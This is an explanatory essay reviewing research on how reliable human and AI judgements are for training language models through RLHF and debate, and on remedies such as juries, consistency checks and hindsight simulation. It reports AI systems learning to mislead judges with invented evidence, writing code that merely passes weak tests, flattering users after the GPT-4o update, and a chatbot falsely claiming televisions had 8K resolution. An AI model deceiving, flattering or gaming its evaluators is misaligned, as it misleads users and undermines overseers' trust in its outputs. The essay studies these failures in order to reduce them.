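| Stories | Model of human verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories | Model of preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The story model already invented evidence before training, but afterwards its inventions were more believable and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people thought to run. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and misled people far less often.

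*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews the original paper's code and finds serious problems. The reward models for the story task were not given the story, so they could reward answers only for how the argument sounded. The language model was given only the opening of each story, which was too little to answer about 86–88% of the questions. Training could therefore still make the model more persuasive, but it couldn't teach it to answer most of the questions correctly.

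They reran one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while getting worse at the real task. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the part with human judges. Only about a third of the programming prompts were cut short, so the programming result may be less affected.

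The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how far ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They may be more relevant to questions about values than to the questions in the experiment. A judge who can read the story can check an argument against it, but a judge deciding between medicine and books can check only the factual parts. The judge can assess the rest only by how good the argument sounds, much like a reward model that wasn't given the story. This is an inference, since neither study used questions about values. Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer model with the information still missing. Its accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so a judge who can't check the answer doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

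### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also saw the problem in a product after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate a reply as soon as they have read it, before they know how the advice turns out. They are also rating answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that situation.

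OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead after users who tried it rated it well. If users' approval was the faulty signal in training, a test that measures their approval will favour the faulty model. Testing a reward model on its own annotators' votes has the same problem.

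The episode is evidence that training on people's immediate reactions can make a widely used model more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The episode is weaker evidence about how much each change contributed, because OpenAI changed more than one thing at once and the explanation comes from the company itself. The ratings also came from ordinary users, and paid annotators told to look for flattery might have given better ones.

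### What sycophantic advice does to people

A sycophantic model can also change the people whose judgements developers collect next. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict with someone were less willing to repair it than people advised by a less agreeable model.

The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. The researchers suggest that this narrowed people's attention to their own side, though they examined this only in an exploratory analysis. If so, this is an unusual kind of one-sided argument, in which the AI takes whichever side the user brings. The results cover only what people said they were willing to do, and someone who was in the right may have little to repair.

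Participants also rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the advice that had made people less willing to reconcile. The next model would give more of that advice, and its users would judge it from the position it had encouraged them to take. Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in their example of the man who comes to approve of conspiracy theories, but here the researchers measured both the change in people and their approval. They did not train another model on the ratings, so this feedback loop is still a prediction.

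### Debaters trained against a biased judge

In debate, the judge's verdict is the reward. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a rhetorical trick gave an advantage of about 59 wins in 100 against an equal opponent, which is again a log-odds of about 0.35. If one debater in five used the trick before training, the earlier table suggests how common it could become.

That comparison leaves out the opponent, who can respond in two ways. One is to copy the trick. If both debaters use jargon, neither gains an advantage, and the verdict depends on the rest of the debate, though the judge may find that harder to follow. Copying doesn't help when the bias favours a particular answer. If a judge is easily moved by stories about individual children, the debater arguing for books can talk about a girl who became a teacher, while the one arguing for an itch cream may have no story as moving. Both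 debaters would then do better by arguing for books, so the system would learn to recommend them.

The other response is to expose the trick. Suppose a trick raises a debater's log-odds of winning by 0.35 when it goes unchallenged, and lowers them by 0.5 when the opponent exposes it and the judge accepts the criticism. The trick raises the log-odds on average only if exposure succeeds less than 41% of the time. Above that rate, training would discourage the trick. This is one way to illustrate the threshold that Irving and Askell proposed, which would differ for each trick and judge.

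None of the debate experiments described here trained debaters against a judge with a known bias. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters through self-play and reported that judges became more accurate, but they did not set out to study how debaters exploit a biased judge.

The first reward model in Wen and colleagues' results table imitated human verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate study, so the language model learned to argue for a judge that resembled a person. But it argued without an opponent, as did the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which used a reward model to make political persuasion more effective. An opponent might have exposed the invented quotations in Wen's experiment by pointing to the source text. It is less clear what an opponent could point to when a debater wins the judge over with a true and touching story about one child.

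## Which changes to the procedure make judgements more reliable?

A developer who wants more reliable judgements can change the questions, the judges, when they are asked or how their answers are combined. Changes that reduce a shared bias are worth more than those that reduce random error, because collecting more answers also reduces random error but doesn't remove a shared bias. However, changes that reduce a shared bias are harder to test when nobody knows the right answer.

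### Asking again and asking differently

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build consistency checks into their data by asking the same question on another day, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking about the same value through different cases. They would handle inconsistent answers according to the cause, dropping or giving less weight to answers from people with no preference, redesigning questions whose answers depend on the wording, and repairing tasks that confuse people.

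Repeating easy questions works better than repeating close ones for finding annotators who aren't trying. Suppose a developer repeats five two-option questions and drops anyone who changes an answer. Someone who answers at random passes 3% of the time. A sincere annotator who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, as people did on the divisive kidney choices, passes 25% of the time. If the five questions are as easy as the easiest kidney choices, she passes about 90% of the time, and the random annotator still passes 3% of the time. Repeating close questions is useful for measuring how strong a preference is, but a changed answer to one is a poor reason to drop anyone.

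Asking the same question in different wordings helps a developer find framing effects but does not necessarily correct them. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other. Averaging the two gives 47%, which does not depend on which wording the developer picks, but the data do not show that this figure is closer to what people would think on reflection.

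These checks take little effort, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether acting on them improves a reward model. They also found that the more consistent annotators gave stricter harm scores, so dropping the others may change whose values count. A developer could instead keep everyone and fit a statistical model that estimates a separate error rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such a model treats someone with no view and someone whose view depends on the wording as differing only in how noisy their answers are, although the second person's answers still carry some information.

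### Order, "don't know" and shorter sessions

Randomising the order of options takes almost no effort and turns a consistent bias into a random one. Suppose 60% of judges would prefer output A if order had no effect, and reading an output first raises the log-odds of choosing it by 0.35. A then gets 68% of the votes when it comes first and 51% when it comes second. A developer who always puts A second will measure 51%, while one who randomises will measure almost 60%. Randomising doesn't improve the individual verdicts, and it can't give a neutral starting point to someone whose principles depend on which case they considered first, so the developer only gets a mixture of both kinds of answer.

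A "don't know" option lets people without a view say so instead of guessing, but annotators who want to finish quickly can also use it to avoid thinking. A developer could offer separate buttons for "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "no view", then check whether people choose "no view" more often as a session goes on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" when comparing two routes in a game, and left those answers out of their analysis. That is reasonable for a game, but on a question about values, the number of people who can't tell is part of the result.

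The evidence for shorter sessions is indirect. People omitted more information in long household surveys, but the Swedish nurses showed no sign of fatigue, and annotation could resemble either case. Shorter sessions cost more if they require more annotators, since each new one has to learn the instructions. If annotators show no difference in the early-or-late comparison used in the household surveys, long sessions are probably harmless for that task.

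### Checklists and training for judges

Courtroom judges are trained and experienced, so they are an obvious group to study for ways to improve judgement. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich argued in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007) that judges make snap judgements that are surprisingly accurate but sometimes lead to errors. They gave judges three questions designed to separate intuitive from deliberate thinkers. Only 15% answered all three correctly and 31% got all three wrong, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers. The judges did worse than Harvard students but better than University of Michigan students. Rachlinski and Wistrich's later review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), also concluded that judges rely heavily on intuition.

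The usual advice is to slow down and follow a procedure. Training material from the Tennessee Courts recommends checklists, breaks and feedback, and points out that checklists help doctors and pilots. Liu and colleagues propose a similar procedure for debate, but did not test it. Before giving a verdict, the judge would assess the evidence for each side, the logic of the arguments and how well each debater answered the other. Across all their stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who reason well may be more likely to mention evidence, in which case a checklist wouldn't necessarily make others reason as well as they do.

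Liu and colleagues also write that such procedures have reduced the variation between courtroom judges. But judges who agree more can still be biased. If every judge uses a checklist that leaves out the same consideration, their verdicts will agree more and may be further from what they would endorse on reflection. This is a particular risk with values. For example, a checklist for choosing between medicine and books might cover how severe the illness is, how long it will last and how many people have it, but include nothing about reading. This would favour the medicine before any debate began.

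A general reminder to think carefully may not be enough, since enforced reflection didn't help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants. Training judges with feedback might work better, because they would find out when an argument had fooled them. But feedback requires known answers, so developers would have to train them on questions of fact and hope that the skill carried over to questions about values.

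A proper test of a checklist would give it to a random half of the judges and see whether a debater's tricks influenced them less. If the checklist halved the 17-point gap in Liu and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need about 1,100 judges in each of four groups, roughly twelve times as many as that experiment had in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A test that large would be expensive, although using the checklist costs little beyond the judges' extra time.

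### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did test a form of training, although its aim was to make people's answers fit the developer's statistical model. Participants compared two routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move cost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. A developer might assume that people judge by the points earned or by the quality of the driving. The researchers tried to make people follow one account or the other in three ways:

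- **Showing the numbers.** With about 40 people per group, displaying the relevant quantity beside each route moved choices significantly towards either account. This works only if the developer already knows how many points everything is worth, in which case there is nothing left to learn.
- **Training.** With ten people per group, lessons and practice also worked for both accounts. When participants then judged a different game, the training still worked for counting points but not for judging the quality of the driving. The researchers suspect that learning the harder calculation and then a new game tired people out. The untrained group also judged mostly by quality already, which left little room for improvement.
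- **Rewording the question.** With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third account significantly moved people towards judging the driving instead.

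These groups are small, and each person made dozens of choices, so a few unusual participants could have considerably affected the results. Answers that fitted the assumed model better also did not always help the system learn more. After people had learned to count points, their choices fitted the model well, but the rewards researchers inferred from those choices led to comparatively poor driving.

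One objection is that this changes people to suit the model, when the developer should do the reverse. In the game, the researchers could plausibly claim to have left people's goals alone, because they had told everyone what the goals were. But nobody can give an annotator a table of points for medicine and books. If a developer taught her to compare gifts by hours of discomfort relieved, her answers might become consistent, pass every repeated-question check and fit the model well because she had stopped considering what reading is worth.

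The paper also suggests using the method less intrusively, by collecting answers to several differently worded questions and keeping them separate. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision. A system trained on both judgements, with labels showing which is which, has more information than one trained on either alone. However, the developer has to pay for each judgement separately.

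### Larger juries

Several judges can vote on each question, but Condorcet's theorem works against them when they share a bias. Suppose that on four questions in five, each judge has a 65% chance of giving the answer they would endorse on reflection. On the remaining fifth, a touching story or a slanted phrase lowers every judge's chance to 40%. Apart from that common influence, they err independently. The majority is then right this often:

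| Judges | Ordinary questions | Questions with the shared bias | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 85% | 25% | 73% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

Larger juries do better on average, but a developer who sees only the last column will miss how they fail on the questions with the shared bias. On those questions, the majority of 101 judges is almost certain to be wrong, and different juries will nearly always give the same wrong answer, which will look like reliability. No increase in jury size can raise the overall figure above 80%.

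Choosing judges with different weaknesses helps more. If the story or phrase affected only half of the 101 judges, and the rest kept their 65% chance, the majority would be right about 70% of the time on those questions instead of 2%. But it is hard to know in advance who is susceptible to what. Recruiting people with different politics may help with a political slant but not with a preference for long answers. Carro and colleagues note that others have recommended using several judges to oversee debates, but that researchers have seldom tested this.

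Voting can also make a trick more effective. If jargon that sways all judges equally lets a debater win 59 debates in 100 before one judge, the same debater would win 73 in 100 before a jury of eleven, and training would reward the jargon more strongly. Similarly, if 60% of people mildly prefer A, juries of eleven will choose A about 75% of the time, and a developer who records only the jury's verdicts will fit a reward gap of 1.12 instead of 0.41. Recording every judge's vote avoids this exaggeration, but the developer still has to pay eleven people for each question.

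### Asking after the consequences

An AI system can get a good immediate rating by raising false hopes. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

In the main task, a chatbot advised a shopper who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products and the shopper couldn't. Another language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared the chatbot's service with the service in another conversation. Under ordinary RLHF, the simulated shopper made this comparison right after deciding. Satisfaction rose during training, but the shopper's benefit fell below zero, so on average the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed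 that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Under RLHS, the simulated shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement before making the comparison, and the chatbot trained this way said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two finished chatbots and rate the service from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

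| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Training on shopping also slightly lowered the model's score on a separate sycophancy test, from 0.685 to 0.667, while ordinary RLHF raised it to 0.700.

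The simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to exaggerate as long as it is independent of what the chatbot told the shopper, even if it is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulation can still teach the chatbot the wrong behaviour, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would be harder to simulate. Each comparison also requires extra computation, or a long wait if the developer uses real outcomes instead.

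For value-laden questions, hindsight helps most with the factual parts. If an AI system persuades an annotator that the cream won't help, a simulated outcome can correct her. But a simulation that shows a child absorbed in a novel may lead her to choose books, and one that shows the same child scratching at night may lead her to choose the cream. Both outcomes could be accurate, so whoever decides which one she sees has much the same influence as a debater with a good story. Hindsight also doesn't help if the advice changes the person's standards, since the man who has come to believe in conspiracy theories would approve of the outcome.

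### Are AI judges a way out?

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired. A developer can show the same case to fresh copies of a model in both orders and with several wordings, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first version. Whether AI judges' verdicts are steadier than people's depends on what the developer does to the judges.

Wu tested fifteen models on a version of the choice-blindness experiment. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. The researcher then calmly thanked it for choosing the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. These error rates are far lower than that of the people who missed 91% of the swaps, but the models still had both answers and their own explanation in their context, while the people saw only the swapped answer.

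Some models seem to have relied on that record. Four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false claims when they had originally given only a choice without an explanation. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rejected almost all false claims either way. But most models gave way under open pressure to change their answers, as the 91% median reported earlier shows. A developer can avoid that problem in ordinary comparisons by taking the first verdict and ending the conversation. It is harder to avoid in a debate, where one side has to argue that the judge's current opinion is wrong.

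Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

An AI judge may take a side on questions that divide people when its developer wants it to recognise the disagreement. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models about 900 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether one patient should undergo a harmful procedure to save four others. The models answered directly, judged arguments for each side, or judged a debate between two copies of a model. They could always choose a neutral answer or a tie. They were generally fairly neutral when answering directly but much more likely to pick a side when judging, especially when comparing two arguments.

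The judges were asked to consider qualities such as relevance and depth, so someone undecided about the four patients could still pick the better argument without taking a side. That distinction may not matter for training, because if a judge usually prefers the arguments for one side, for whatever reason, the reward model will learn to score that side higher.

Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges kept their initial stance whichever models were debating. They infer this from the share of ties, which hardly changed with the debaters. This is limited evidence, since a judge could declare the same number of ties while choosing different winners. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

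A jury of copies of one model would not solve the problem, because the copies would share nearly all their biases, like the judges in the third column of the jury table. Different models may also share many biases if they learned from similar data. AI judges are therefore most useful for finding effects of order and wording cheaply, and for cases where people have already checked that the models' verdicts match their own. They can't show what people think about a contested question that people haven't been asked.

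### Leaving the question open

If the answers to a question change with its wording, its order or the choice of debaters, a developer can decline to train on any of them. The simplest rule is to keep a verdict only when the judge is confident, but this helps only if confidence tracks accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges of claims about COVID-19 improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%. After a consultancy, where they heard only one side, their score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Keeping only confident verdicts would therefore be risky after a debate and riskier after a consultancy.

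Relying on stability is safer. A developer could write four versions of each question, combining two wordings with two orders, give each version to a separate group, and keep the question only if the same answer clearly wins in all four. This requires about four times as many judges. It also removes many of the close calls that a system could use to learn how people trade one value against another, and it would not detect a bias that all four versions share.

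Leaving a question out of the data doesn't teach the system to leave it open. A reward model will still score answers to that question, based on what it learned from easier ones. The developer could instead label the two answers as a tie, but that label only marks them as equally good. The label would be the same whether everyone was indifferent, half the population strongly favoured each side, or nobody had thought about the question. To teach a system to say that people disagree, a developer has to collect and reward answers that do so, and record why each question stayed open.

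Letting judges abstain also changes what debaters gain by confusing them. If an undecided debate counts as half a win for each side, a debater who expects to win only 30% of the time does better by muddling the issue until the judge abstains. Counting an undecided debate as a loss for both would remove that incentive, but it would also punish debaters who had honestly shown that the question was close.

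Some decisions can't wait for stable answers. If a family has to choose a gift by Friday, an AI system can still help by giving the reasons for each option without recommending either. But a hospital with one kidney and two patients has to give it to someone before it spoils. If people's judgements don't settle who should get it, the hospital needs a rule, such as holding a lottery or choosing the patient who has waited longest, and the choice of rule also depends on values.
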